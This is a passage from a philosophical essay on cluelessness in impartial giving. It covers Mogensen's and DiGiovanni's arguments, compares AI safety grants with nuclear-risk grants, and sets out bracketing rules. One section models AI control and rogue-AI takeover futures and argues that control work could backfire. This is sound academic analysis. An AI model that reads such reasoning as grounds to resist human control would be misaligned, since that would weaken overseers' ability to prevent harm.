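With 100 trillion future lives at stake, *L* is 10 if saving the child changes the risk of extinction by one part in 10 trillion, and 10,000 if it changes it by one part in 10 billion. In the second case, the child's own life hardly affects the comparison. A donor whose credence *w* runs from 0.4 to 0.6 has no preference in either case. If *w* runs from 0.46 to 0.54, she prefers bed nets when *L* is 10 but has no preference when *L* is 10,000. If the indirect stakes are high enough, even a slightly imprecise credence leaves her without a preference, as long as its range extends to both sides of one half.

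Mogensen concedes that he cannot prove that a rational donor's range must do so. There is no accepted account of how wide an imprecise credence should be, given the evidence, and we may not always be in a position to know what our evidence is. His case rests largely on an intuition, which he considers strong and common enough to put the burden of proof on those who deny it. Lewis thinks we can nearly always give a best guess, so he would be unlikely to accept that burden.

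A commenter in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, an online discussion of the paper, objects that economists know how to deal with conflicting studies and, for example, have come to distrust simple comparisons between countries. Such expertise could narrow the range of credences about whether bed nets increase the population. It would help much less with whether a larger population makes extinction more likely, because there are no studies of extinction itself.

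The result may also depend on which other options are available. Mogensen grants that E-admissibility would forbid giving to Make-A-Wish if, under each probability function, some third charity did better. Cluelessness might also remain a problem without imprecise credences, since *Simplifying cluelessness* (Trammell 2019) offers a formal account of it that does not use them.

Donors who accept the first premise might turn to projects that try to prevent extinction directly, which Mogensen discusses only briefly. The results of these projects would unfold over periods too long for anyone to observe, so he thinks we have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record where people have been able to test them. He expects that a donor who follows maximality would not be obliged to support this work, but he says the question needs further study.

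This part is weaker than the part about bed nets, because a lack of evidence that a project works is not a reason to think it might do harm. If a project lowered the risk of extinction by even one part in 10 trillion under every function, it would be worth 10 lives under every function. To show that such a project is incomparable to a wish, Mogensen would need reasons to think that it could raise the risk, as he has for bed nets. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them, takes the long term seriously and does not understate our uncertainty.

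### The argument from unawareness

So far the donor has known what she is uncertain about, such as whether bed nets increase the population and whether that would be good. Unawareness means never having thought of a possibility, or being able to conceive of it only too coarsely to evaluate it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. Some people thought importing coal was a viable alternative, and climate change, now one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower, played no part in the decision. They count absent-mindedness as limited awareness too, because a possibility that slips someone's mind influences her choice as little as one she lacks the concepts for. They also argue that people can expect to become aware of new possibilities without being able to predict which.

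DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that because we cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter, the standard method of expected value is ill-suited to impartial altruism. In June 2026 he restated the whole argument in three premises:

1. The normative premise: to be justified in preferring one act to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could weigh up all the possible consequences, would assign it the higher expected value.
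2. The conceptual premise: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting this idealised self to value one act more highly than the other, or to value them equally.
3. The empirical premise: our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is that coarse, because of unawareness if nothing else.

DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. This goes much further than Mogensen's conclusion about two charities, and it doesn't depend on maximality or on sets of probability functions, which he treats as one way to model the problem. He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because a person can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that don't come from adding up consequences across the universe.

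An online competition in 2026 invited essays against the argument. The judges said the entries had not significantly changed their minds, and in September DiGiovanni published clarifications because several entrants had misread his premises. The normative premise does not require us to *know* what our idealised self would think, because we can form an expectation without knowing. For example, if we had exactly as much reason to believe that it would assign an act a value of 10 as −10, and likewise for every other number and its negative, we should expect a value of zero. DiGiovanni also accepts that we have impartial reasons to give to an effective charity, but he thinks we have reasons against it too, and that the balance favours neither side.

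### A value for the outcomes nobody has thought of

One way to include unconceived outcomes in a calculation is to add a catch-all, a single extra outcome that stands for everything else. In Steele and Stefánsson's main example, a conservationist in 1920s Australia is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it doesn't, but not that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Had she been more cautious, she might have added a third possibility, "something I haven't thought of".

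It is hard to say what value she should give the catch-all. The moth might destroy native plants, or it might wipe out a second weed. To give the catch-all a single value, she would have to average the outcomes in it, weighted by their probabilities, and she can't do that without knowing what they are. She cares only about weeds and pests, though, which limits how good or bad a surprise can be. An impartial altruist cares about everything that could happen to anyone, so a catch-all may contain futures that differ enormously in value. Suppose the outcomes the altruist has thought of have a total probability of 0.8 and an average value of 1, while the catch-all has a probability of 0.2 and a value that could reasonably be anything from −100 to 100. The expected value of the altruist's act could then be anything from −19.2 to 20.8. DiGiovanni objects that any exact number in that range would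 be arbitrary.

Greaves and MacAskill objected in 2025 that unawareness is no more of a problem for expected value than ordinary uncertainty. In both cases, they argue, we lack information about what might happen but can still make trade-offs between the possibilities. DiGiovanni replies that we can say exactly what the possible outcomes are under ordinary uncertainty, but not under unawareness. An impartial altruist's values depend on the details of outcomes, so on this view her expected values under unawareness are not well defined.

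The contrast is less sharp than his reply suggests, because nobody describes an outcome completely. "My train is late" covers many different days, some wonderful and some fatal, but a commuter can still judge how bad it would be because she knows roughly what late trains usually lead to. We can judge an outcome's value with only a rough idea of the typical case, so DiGiovanni has to argue that we lack even this for the long-run future.

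Lewis would answer that even a rough idea is enough, as long as our guesses are a little better than chance. DiGiovanni grants that research on forecasting weakly supports this. But he says that the hypotheses that occur to us may be a biased sample, in which case our guesses track something other than the truth, and that it is unclear how to weigh these two considerations against each other.

### Why the unknown effects might not cancel

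The catch-all doesn't affect a choice if it has the same probability and value whichever act the agent chooses, because it then adds the same amount to each act's expected value, however uncertain that amount is. William MacAskill and Nate Soares defend roughly this position. They argue that because we don't know whether the consequences we are unaware of are good or bad on balance, we should treat the good and bad ones as cancelling in expectation. This extends Greaves's treatment of simple cluelessness to effects that nobody has imagined.

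DiGiovanni denies that ignorance of the direction makes the two sides exactly equal. Whenever we discover a consequence we had overlooked, we learn something about those we are still overlooking, and this upsets the symmetry. Suppose a charity has discovered ten side effects of its work over the years, seven of them bad. If it began by treating every proportion of bad effects as equally likely, its credence that the next one will be bad should be 8/12, or two thirds. But people may notice harms sooner than benefits, because those who are harmed complain, in which case the undiscovered effects might be mostly good.

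A critic can accept this and reply that if discoveries show which way our estimates err, we should correct the estimates and act on the improved ones. DiGiovanni answers that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions, and that the overall correction is unclear. In the September clarifications he stresses that the problem comes from effects that we conceive only coarsely and about which our information conflicts, not from effects about which we have no information. This applies Greaves's conditions for complex cluelessness to effects that nobody has yet described in detail.

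His reply succeeds against exact cancellation, which would be a remarkable coincidence once we have any evidence about the unknown effects. But someone with precise credences can rank the options without exact cancellation. She could estimate that the unknown effects of bed nets are slightly more likely to be bad than good, and include that in her calculation. In the example of the donor, if *L* is 10,000 and *w* is 0.499, the expected value of bed nets is 1 − 20, or −19 lives, and Make-A-Wish ranks higher. If *w* is 0.501, bed nets are worth 21 lives. Without exact cancellation, high stakes make the ranking depend on differences in credence too small for anyone to defend. This makes DiGiovanni's charge of arbitrariness stronger than the usual complaint that 0.75 is no better than 0.75001, because here the difference changes what the donor should do.

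### Everyday decisions

Richard Ngo objects that the argument would imply we are also clueless about ordinary choices. Even in fairly simple practical problems, we lack a precise model of the consequences and are unaware of some possibilities. We are presumably not clueless about those problems, so he asks why we should be clueless about doing good impartially.

Greaves raises a similar doubt about complex cluelessness. A government considering war, or a person considering having children, changing jobs or giving up caffeine, also faces good arguments on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Most people cope with this, and someone who was always paralysed by such decisions would seem unwell, so perhaps donors who feel paralysed are making the same mistake. Or her three conditions may not explain what troubles donors. The commenter in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* says that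 a similar argument would apply to his own self-interest, but that he still won't wander blindly into the road outside his hotel.

*Resource guide* (DiGiovanni, 2025) lists the objection that complexity is a matter of degree, and DiGiovanni confirms in his September clarifications that he claims only a difference of degree between everyday and impartial comparisons. His test is whether a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse picture. He thinks that impartial comparisons do and many everyday ones do not. We understand the mechanisms behind large-scale effects much less well, and people who study them have often discovered considerations that turned an apparently good plan into a bad one.

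If the man in the hotel considers only his own interests, the foreseeable effect of walking into traffic is much larger than anything else that might follow from it. This resembles the first row of the table, where *L* is 0.5 and the direct effect determines the choice whatever the agent believes about the other effects. But if he asks which choice would be better for the universe as a whole, *L* becomes enormous again, since an accident would change who exists in every later generation. His confidence that he should look before he crosses does not come from an estimate of those effects. To refute the empirical premise, Ngo would need an everyday choice that we can justify on impartial grounds, and the most familiar examples seem to have other justifications.

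The empirical premise is still very strong, because it covers any two acts. One entrant in the competition imagines a button that would certainly wipe out humanity. Someone sure that extinction would be bad could justify not pressing it, even with a coarse view of the future. The entrant then gradually makes the case more realistic, so that the threat might fail, or survivors might learn from it. At some point the justification no longer holds, but it isn't obvious that this must happen before we reach any choice that real people face. DiGiovanni's general reasons for pessimism make it likely that many real comparisons fail his test, but establishing that all of them do would require looking at particular pairs of acts.

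### Acts that seem plainly better

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends consequentialism, holds that some acts are obviously better than others on impartial grounds. He concludes that any argument to the contrary must have a false premise, even if we can't say which. People often respond to sceptics the same way. Someone who hears a clever proof that she doesn't know she has hands can be more confident that she has them than that every step of the proof is sound.

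DiGiovanni replies that we can't tell by intuition alone that one act has better total consequences than another. An act is better overall only because of how its possible consequences add up, so a belief that it is better can be no more secure than our beliefs about those consequences. They are too numerous and complicated for us to add up reliably by intuition. Similarly, he argues that a rule of thumb gives us an impartial reason to prefer one act to another only if we have grounds for thinking that the rule tracks total consequences. In September he added that he rejects only intuitive verdicts on which of two acts is better overall, not intuition in general.

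His reply is persuasive for the long-run part of the comparison. We can see that we have hands, but nobody has ever observed the total consequences of an act, so nobody has had a chance to learn what acts with good total consequences look like. But Chappell can point out that the normative premise is itself a philosophical claim, supported partly by its intuitive appeal. If intuitions about particular acts are suspect because the subject is so complicated, it is fair to ask why an intuition about what justifies every impartial preference should be more reliable. DiGiovanni can answer that judging an act's total consequences requires estimating its effects over millions of years, while judging a general principle does not.

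The two may also have different judgements in mind. Most people are sure that a boy who sees another boy drowning should pull him out if he can. They would remain sure even if told that the rescue would change the identities of billions of people and that nobody could estimate the result. This suggests that their confidence comes at least partly from what the rescuer owes the drowning boy, and not from a view about total consequences. DiGiovanni's argument does not affect that reason for the rescue, but the reason gives little help to a donor choosing between two ways of protecting strangers she will never meet.

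## What cluelessness does to the ranking of AI and nuclear work

Even if a donor has settled the probability of each catastrophe and how much each grant would lower it, she may still be unable to rank AI work against nuclear work. People do both largely to preserve humanity's future, and she may not know whether that future will be good.

### Exact probabilities and an unknown future

Call the value of the preserved future V. If an AI catastrophe and a nuclear catastrophe would destroy the same future, the AI grant is better than the nuclear grant by

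V × (reduction by AI grant − reduction by nuclear grant) + (near-term benefit of AI grant − near-term benefit of nuclear grant)

Under function 2 in the three-grant example, the AI grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by 20 millionths and the nuclear grant lowers it by 1 millionth. Suppose, for illustration, that V is either +100 or −10 units for each millionth. Before counting near-term benefits, the AI grant leads by 1,900 units if V is +100, and the nuclear grant leads by 190 units if V is −10.

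When V is −10, the long-run effects are −200 for the AI grant and −10 for the nuclear grant. The nuclear grant ranks higher only because it does less to preserve a bad future. Keeping the money would be better than making either grant, unless the near-term benefits outweigh the long-run harm.

A single credence about V restores the ranking. If the foundation's credence in the good future is *g*, the expected value of V is 110*g* − 10, which is positive when *g* is above 1/11, or about 0.09. A foundation whose credence in the good future ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 has no ranking, even though it holds exact probabilities for both catastrophes. A foundation whose credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 still prefers the AI grant, because its whole range is above the threshold. The threshold is low because the good future is ten times as good as the bad one is bad. If the bad future were worth −100, the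 threshold would be 0.5, and a foundation whose credence ranged from 0.4 to 0.6 would have no ranking.

V can also be positive but too small to make the AI grant better. If the nuclear grant's near-term benefits exceed the AI grant's by 95 units, the AI grant is better only if V is above 5.

### Why the future might not be worth preserving

The Sentience Institute notes, in an essay that collects arguments on both sides, that the priority of preventing extinction depends on the assumption that human survival and expansion into space would be highly valuable. The main reason to doubt this assumption is the suffering that such a future might contain. People already keep enormous numbers of animals in bad conditions, and a civilization spread over many planets might do the same to conscious software on a far larger scale. Some moral views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness,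 and on those views such a future could be bad even if most of its inhabitants were happy. A donor who cannot say how much weight to give these views has reason to be unsure of V, even if she does not accept any of them.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing extinction is good on balance. They point out that without us, another species from Earth, an extraterrestrial civilization or an uncontrolled AI system might settle the universe, and they think the results could be worse than if our descendants did. V is therefore the difference between a future with humanity in charge and one without. A human future may be worth preserving even if it is disappointing, or not worth preserving even if it is good, depending on whether others would use the space better.

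A common reply to doubts about V is that we should keep humanity going and let wiser descendants decide. If they discover that settling space would do more harm than good, they can choose not to. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Lukas Gloor, who reports that some people think this reply makes preventing extinction a top priority even for someone with only a 1 to 20 per cent credence in the views on which good futures count for most. Gloor thinks they give the reply far too much weight. Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain that it is weak because most of the expected harm probably comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than we would. If nine tenths of the harm comes from such futures, careful descendants could prevent at most the remaining tenth.

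Whatever weight the reply deserves, it favours AI work somewhat more than nuclear work, because survivors of a nuclear war might still make decisions about the long-run future, while people who had lost control to AI systems could not.

### Two catastrophes with different aftermaths

Using a single V for both risks is a simplification. An AI takeover might leave a civilization of machines that spreads through space, whereas an existential nuclear catastrophe might leave survivors who rebuild something permanently poorer, or a planet without people where another intelligent species could evolve. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, argues more generally that the value of preventing extinction depends on how we would go extinct. A participant in *Discussion Thread*, part of an online debate about existential choices, thinks that most existential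 risk from AI does not involve human extinction, though a noticeable fraction does.

Let F be the value of the future if neither catastrophe happens, A its value after an AI takeover, and N its value after an existential nuclear catastrophe. The AI grant then preserves F − A for each millionth of risk it removes, and the nuclear grant preserves F − N. With reductions of 20 and 1 and more invented values, the long-run effects are:

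| | F | A | N | AI grant | Nuclear grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither catastrophe leaves anything of value | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Machines build a future nearly as good as ours | 100 | 96 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Machines build a better future than ours | 100 | 150 | 0 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Survivors of nuclear war rebuild most of what we would have had | 100 | 0 | 90 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Our future is bad and the machines' is worse | −10 | −50 | 0 | 800 | −10 |

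So whether someone is optimistic or pessimistic about humanity, the strength of her long-run reason to fund AI safety depends on how much worse she expects the machines to do. The long-run case for nuclear work depends on whether our future is better than what would follow a nuclear catastrophe, and not directly on how humanity compares with the machines.

The table leaves out the risk from AI that a world still faces after escaping nuclear catastrophe. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20 per cent, the nuclear grant preserves 0.8 × F + 0.2 × A − N for each millionth. With F at 100, A at 90 and N at 0, that is 98. But if an AI takeover would fill space with suffering, so that A is −1,000, the nuclear grant preserves −120 and the AI grant 1,100. Assuming such a bad takeover therefore strengthens the long-run case for AI work and reverses the case for nuclear work. A donor can resist this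 grim result by denying that A could be so low, or by giving the deaths of living people a weight of their own, but not by improving her estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

### DiGiovanni's altruist and AI control

DiGiovanni works through the doubts about AI safety in his 2025 series by imagining an altruist who wants to increase welfare across the universe. She is considering work on AI control, which means methods for keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have the wrong goals. She asks whether a future run by people would be better than one run by AI systems, since some people's motives are frightening and people may be unusually stubborn about philosophy. She also asks whether her work would lower the risk. It might speed up AI development, make companies complacent, draw colleagues away from something more useful, or even intensify a race that ends in a war with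 new weapons. She finds that whether the work would do good depends on her guesses about these points, and that she has little basis for any of them.

DiGiovanni separates doubts about outcome robustness from doubts about implementation robustness. An intervention has outcome robustness if changing its target, such as the chance of an AI takeover, in the intended direction would make the world better. It has implementation robustness if it would change the target in that direction without side effects that outweigh the gain. He thinks AI control has neither kind of robustness.

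His formal model has four possible long-run futures. In the first three, a civilization from Earth settles space after permanently adopting the values of rogue AI systems, of fairly benevolent people or of fairly malevolent people. The fourth covers everything else, including extinction. Work on AI control changes the probability of each future, and its total effect is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the value of the corresponding future.

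| | Change in probability, in percentage points | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent people | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent people | whatever makes the four changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Everything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

DiGiovanni then gives pairs of estimates from within these ranges. In one, AI control lowers the chance of the rogue future by 2 percentage points, of which 1 goes to benevolent people, 0.9 to everything else and 0.1 to malevolent people. If the four values are 0.7 for rogue AI, 2 for benevolent people, 0 for everything else and −0.2 for malevolent people, the effect on expected value is −0.014 + 0.02 + 0 − 0.0002, or +0.0058. If the benevolent future is instead worth 0.2, the effect is −0.0122. The effect is positive only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the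 rogue one.

Another pair concerns implementation. The total effect of AI control is +0.0005 if it lowers the chance of the rogue future by half a percentage point, but −0.0045 if it raises that chance by the same amount at the expense of the "everything else" category. In a third pair, AI control lowers the chance of a takeover equally in both cases. The effect is +0.0010 if all of that probability moves to the benevolent future, but −0.0003 if only a fifth does, because the rest goes to outcomes worse than a takeover.

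### Are the ranges reasonable?

DiGiovanni says he made up the exact numbers, and that this is his point, since he sees no reason to prefer narrower ranges. Only the relative sizes of the changes in probability matter, because dividing them all by a billion would not alter any of the signs. The example therefore works even if nobody's career could change the chance of a takeover by two percentage points.

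Whether control is good depends on what would happen in the cases where it prevents a takeover. In DiGiovanni's first pair, the rogue future is worth 0.7. The futures that replace it have an average value of 0.99 when the benevolent future is worth 2, and 0.09 when it is worth 0.2. For that reason alone, control is good in the first case and bad in the second. So a defender of AI safety has to argue that, under every reasonable function, what replaces a takeover is better on average than the takeover. Arguing that a benevolent human future would be better is not enough. In the third pair, it is better by 0.5 in both cases, but control is still bad if the benevolent future replaces fewer than about 38 per cent of the prevented takeovers.

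Some of the width in the model comes from letting the parameters vary separately. DiGiovanni treats the values of the four futures as independent for simplicity, but many uncertainties should affect several of them at once. For example, if conscious software can have very good lives, that probably raises the value of both the rogue future and the benevolent one. If the three ranges for changes in probability also vary freely, the chance of a malevolent human future could rise or fall by as much as 4.6 points. That would be a bigger change than any he estimates directly, and it is hard to believe that the largest effect of AI control would be on whether malevolent people rule. A carefully chosen set of functions would rule out many of these combinations of parameter values.

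It would not obviously rule out all the negative ones. The midpoints of the ranges give an effect of about +0.0019, so someone willing to average would conclude that AI control is worthwhile. DiGiovanni rejects such averages as arbitrary, but he invites critics to show that a more detailed breakdown of the futures would allow a comparison. The "everything else" category is the natural place to start, since its value ranges from worse than extinction without successors to better than most benevolent futures.

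DiGiovanni says that Carl Shulman, Matthew Adelstein and Joe Carlsmith have argued that mainstream work on existential risk looks good even after counting highly speculative considerations. He thinks their argument needs to be stated much more carefully. Shulman's part of it bears directly on the ranges. He says that people who actually search for considerations that could rival the main ones find a manageable number, far fewer than the thousands sceptics expect. If he is right, a donor can examine each large effect in turn and has less reason to fear what remains. Shulman also rejects imprecise credences altogether, for much the same practical reasons as Lewis.

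DiGiovanni answers that even a short list of considerations can produce too many combinations to assess. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future yield 1,024 kinds of future, each containing scenarios of very different value. I think Shulman is more persuasive about the direct effects of AI control, which people can study one at a time, than about the value of a machine civilization. Greaves and MacAskill go further than Shulman here. They say that no reasonable representor contains any probability function on which spending on AI risk saves 0.001 lives or fewer per $100. That excludes every function on which the spending backfires, and the doubts about A seem enough on their own to show that this excludes too much.

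### How each kind of work could backfire

The most familiar danger in AI safety research is that it speeds up AI. A method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which attracts investment. Suppose that each month of lost preparation raises the existential risk from AI by a tenth of a percentage point, or 1,000 millionths. An AI grant that directly removes 20 millionths of risk then does net harm if it also brings powerful AI forward by more than about 14 hours. A delay of the same length would double the grant's benefit, and nobody can estimate one grant's effect on the timing of AI to within a day.

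Shulman discussed a hypothetical person whose credence that her work speeds up AI runs from 0.4 to 0.6. He called this range suspiciously convenient, because no other range of that width averages to exactly one half. Under maximality, however, the range need not be centred on one half. If the work's only important effect is on timing, a range from 0.45 to 0.65 also leaves her without a view on whether the work is good. Shulman's objection does work against someone who is willing to average the range but still claims to have no idea whether the work is good.

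Nuclear work has this problem too. Arms reductions could weaken deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate. With fewer weapons to destroy, an enemy might hope to disarm the other side in a surprise attack, and allies who no longer trusted a smaller arsenal to protect them might build their own nuclear weapons. But a war fought with fewer weapons should do less damage. Suppose that reductions raise the chance of nuclear war from 30 to 33 per cent but halve the chance that such a war becomes an existential catastrophe, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The existential risk falls from 0.3 to about 0.17 per cent. If a nuclear war that is not an existential catastrophe still kills a billion people, expected deaths among people now alive rise from about 320 million to about 340 million. The reductions would then be good for the long run, if V is positive, and bad for the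 present. With different figures, the reverse could be true.

Some nuclear measures avoid this conflict better than others. Forecasters expected reviews of safeguards against accidental launch to reduce nuclear risk considerably, and these reviews do not require either side to give up weapons. But a safeguard that slows a launch might tempt an enemy to strike first. Analysts are uncertain how large that effect is, but they know what to look for.

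Both kinds of work can also do harm by drawing people away from better work. If the AI grant hires a researcher who would otherwise have worked on nuclear risk, the foundation has to subtract what she would have achieved there from the grant's value. In the three-grant example, this subtraction hardly matters under function 2, but under function 1 a grant's worth of nuclear work is ten times as valuable as the AI grant.

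### Does the doubt fall equally on both?

DiGiovanni accepts that we can sometimes trust our judgement without a full model of the consequences, but only if we deeply understand the mechanisms involved and have consistently succeeded in similar cases. Nuclear work comes closer to meeting these conditions, at least for the next few decades. Governments have had nuclear weapons for eighty years, the main ways a nuclear war could start are familiar, and inspectors can count dismantled warheads. The worst AI outcomes would involve a kind of agent nobody has dealt with before.

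That contrast is easy to exaggerate. The eighty-one years without a nuclear attack could be due to wise policy, luck or deterrence that would have worked anyway, so they do not show which nuclear projects succeed. AI researchers can test a control method on existing systems and learn within days whether it stops those systems from misbehaving, though the results may not carry over to more capable ones. Nuclear analysts have the right systems to study but can run almost no experiments. They cannot, for example, rerun a crisis with and without a hotline between the two capitals.

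*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, uses nuclear war as an example of doubt taken too far. It argues that we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to be worse, from an impartial point of view, than not starting one, and that someone who loses sight of this has gone badly wrong. That judgement is hard to give up, but a nuclear grant is several steps away from the decision to start a war. A donor could be sure that war would be terrible and still doubt that a particular treaty makes it less likely. We can also make the same kind of judgement about AI, since deliberately releasing a system that was going to kill everyone would seem just as plainly wrong.

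Over the longest periods, I see little reason to think that the effects of nuclear work are easier to predict than those of AI work. Greaves and MacAskill imagine altruists in the Middle Ages who care about the far future. They would probably have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution. A donor who prevents a nuclear war today has just as little idea of what the people she saves will do with the next million years. The world she preserves will go on to build powerful AI, so she shares most of the AI donor's uncertainty about what that world will become. She avoids only the uncertainty about whether safety research itself does good.

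*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in the 2026 competition, challenges DiGiovanni to say where understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. If this is a matter of degree, our understanding may be good enough for one cause and too coarse for the other. A donor could then be justified in thinking that better launch safeguards make the world better while suspending judgement about AI control. DiGiovanni would answer that our understanding of both is too coarse once the donor counts all their consequences. To defend treating them differently, the donor would have to identify a long-run doubt that affects AI control but not launch safeguards. The effect of safety research on the speed of AI development is a plausible candidate, whereas doubt about the value of the human future affects both.

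### Three different conclusions

People who say that cluelessness undermines these causes may mean that neither ranks above the other, or that neither ranks above doing nothing. These claims are independent. Suppose the AI grant is worth +10 under one function and −1 under another, while the nuclear grant is worth +1 under both. The nuclear grant is then better than doing nothing, while the AI grant is incomparable with doing nothing. But the two grants are incomparable with each other, so it would be a mistake to prefer the nuclear grant just because it is better than doing nothing under both functions.

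Two grants can also be comparable with each other when neither is comparable with doing nothing. Suppose an AI grant and a nuclear grant each remove 5 millionths of risk and preserve the same future, which is worth either +100 or −100 for each millionth. Their near-term benefits are 3 for AI and 2 for nuclear work. The AI grant is then worth 503 or −497, and the nuclear grant 502 or −498. Each is incomparable with doing nothing, but the AI grant is better than the nuclear grant by 1 in both cases, because V, the value of the future, cancels out. This could easily happen with two similar AI safety projects, but it is much less likely between AI and nuclear work, since the two seldom remove the same amount of risk and their aftermaths differ.

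Which comparisons matter depends on who is choosing. A foundation that must spend its money on one of the two causes only needs to compare them with each other. A graduate who would give up a career she loves to work on either cause also needs to compare each with staying in that career. If both are incomparable with staying, she has no impartial reason to switch.

A more modest conclusion is that cluelessness removes the long-run argument for each cause but not the near-term one. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an article on the website Utilitarianism.net, disputes even the loss of the long-run argument. It suggests that an argument from cluelessness should at least exempt work on existential risk, and adds that we also seem to have good reason to save lives here and now. But this near-term reason can decide between the grants only if the donor leaves the long-run effects out of the calculation.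 Being unsure of them is not enough, because if the long-run difference might be 1,900 or −190, a near-term difference of 50 does not settle the ranking. She needs either a principle that lets her set those effects aside, such as bracketing, or a reason that never depended on total consequences.

Some donors would rank the grants differently if they set the long run aside. Under function 2, a donor who is confident that the future is good, and that either catastrophe would destroy it, prefers the AI grant. If she counts only people now alive, and assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill them all, she should prefer the nuclear grant as long as it removes more than about 1/1,900 of the risk of any nuclear war. That threshold would be considerably lower under function 1, where the AI grant saves only 4,000 of these people, or if most AI takeovers would leave people alive.

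## Proposals for choosing when the ranking gives out

A donor who cannot rank AI work against nuclear work by their total consequences still has to decide what to do with her money. Some proposals leave part of the consequences out of the comparison, while others count them all without requiring every function in her representor to agree.

### Bracketing

Bracketing means basing a choice on the consequences about which one is not clueless and setting the others aside. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turn this idea into an exact rule. They divide consequences by beneficiary, who may be a person, a short stretch of a person's life, or even a region of space and time. Their first example is Mogensen's choice between bed nets and a wish for a sick child, with invented values:

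| Expected value | Bed nets | Make-A-Wish |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Sick child | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations | −70 to 5 | 5 |
| Total | −60 to 15 | 6 |

The totals leave the donor without a preference only because the third row counts future generations. Without that row, bed nets win by 10 to 1.

Kollin and colleagues offer two versions of the rule. Under bottom-up bracketing, the donor looks at each beneficiary separately and sets aside those for whom some functions favour one act and some the other. She then adds up the value for everyone left and compares the totals. Under top-down bracketing, she looks for groups whose combined value she can compare between the acts, but could not compare if anyone were added. She prefers an act if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. Both versions favour bed nets here, because the two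 children are the only beneficiaries left under the first and form the only such group under the second.

This is an alternative to maximising expected value, not a shortcut for people who lack the time to do so. Clifton explains the motive in a less formal account of the paper. The donor has a reason to buy nets because the child is at risk of malaria, and not knowing how the nets would affect everybody else does not cancel that reason.

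### Dominance and cycles

The two versions can disagree, as in this example adapted from one in the paper. An enemy will attack either a northern or a southern city, and the foundation's credence that it will be the northern one ranges from 0 to 1. Shelters would save one person in a village and ten in whichever city the enemy attacks. Food stores would save twenty in whichever city the enemy spares, where people would otherwise starve.

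| Lives saved | Village | Northern city | Southern city | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters, attack on the north | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Shelters, attack on the south | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Food, attack on the north | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Food, attack on the south | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Food saves nine more people wherever the attack comes. But shelters are better for the northern city if the credence in a northern attack is above two thirds, and food is better if it is below. The same is true of the southern city, with north and south swapped. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets both cities aside, leaves only the village, and selects the shelters. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an act is better if it has the better result however things turn out. Top-down bracketing selects food, because the foundation can compare the totals for all three places together. Kollin and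 colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

This proposal also has an odd result. If there is a second village where shelters also save one person, shelters rank higher for the first village and the northern city together, and for the second village and the southern city together. But food ranks higher for all four places together. The paper defends this by arguing that the two cities together give a strong reason for food that neither gives alone.

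Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose three acts have these values for two people, and the donor's credence in some event runs from 0 to 1:

| | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Act B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Act C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The donor is clueless about whether A or B is better for the second person, so she chooses A, which is better for the first. She prefers B to C for the same reason. But C is better than A for the second person by at least 8 whatever happens. This outweighs the first person's loss of 2, so she prefers C to A.

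When her ranking of the three acts runs in a circle, no act is best. Kollin and colleagues answer that she can use a rule designed for circular rankings. One such rule excludes an act only if some other act ranks above both it and everything it ranks above. This rule keeps all three acts but excludes a slightly worse copy of A.

The more serious threat is a series of trades. Suppose she holds A and can swap it, in turn, for a slightly worse copy of A, for B, or for C. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take C over A at the last step, and B over waiting for C at the step before. Since she prefers even the worse copy of A to B, she accepts the copy at once, although she could have kept A. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her first discard every plan that ordinary comparison of total value forbids. C beats both A and its copy under every function, so only the plans that end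 in B or C remain, and bracketing then selects B. But this means she chooses B over the worse copy of A, against her own ranking of the two. They also admit that their rule may not recommend gathering information when she plainly should.

### Whose good is at stake

A pseudonymous essay in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a collection of replies to DiGiovanni's argument, defends the bottom-up version. According to the essay, altruistic reasons come from individual people, not from totals. If one person has a complaint against one of two acts and nobody else has a complaint against either, nothing justifies overriding that person. In the example of the two cities, the villager can complain about the food stores, while the shelters cannot be called the worse choice for either city.

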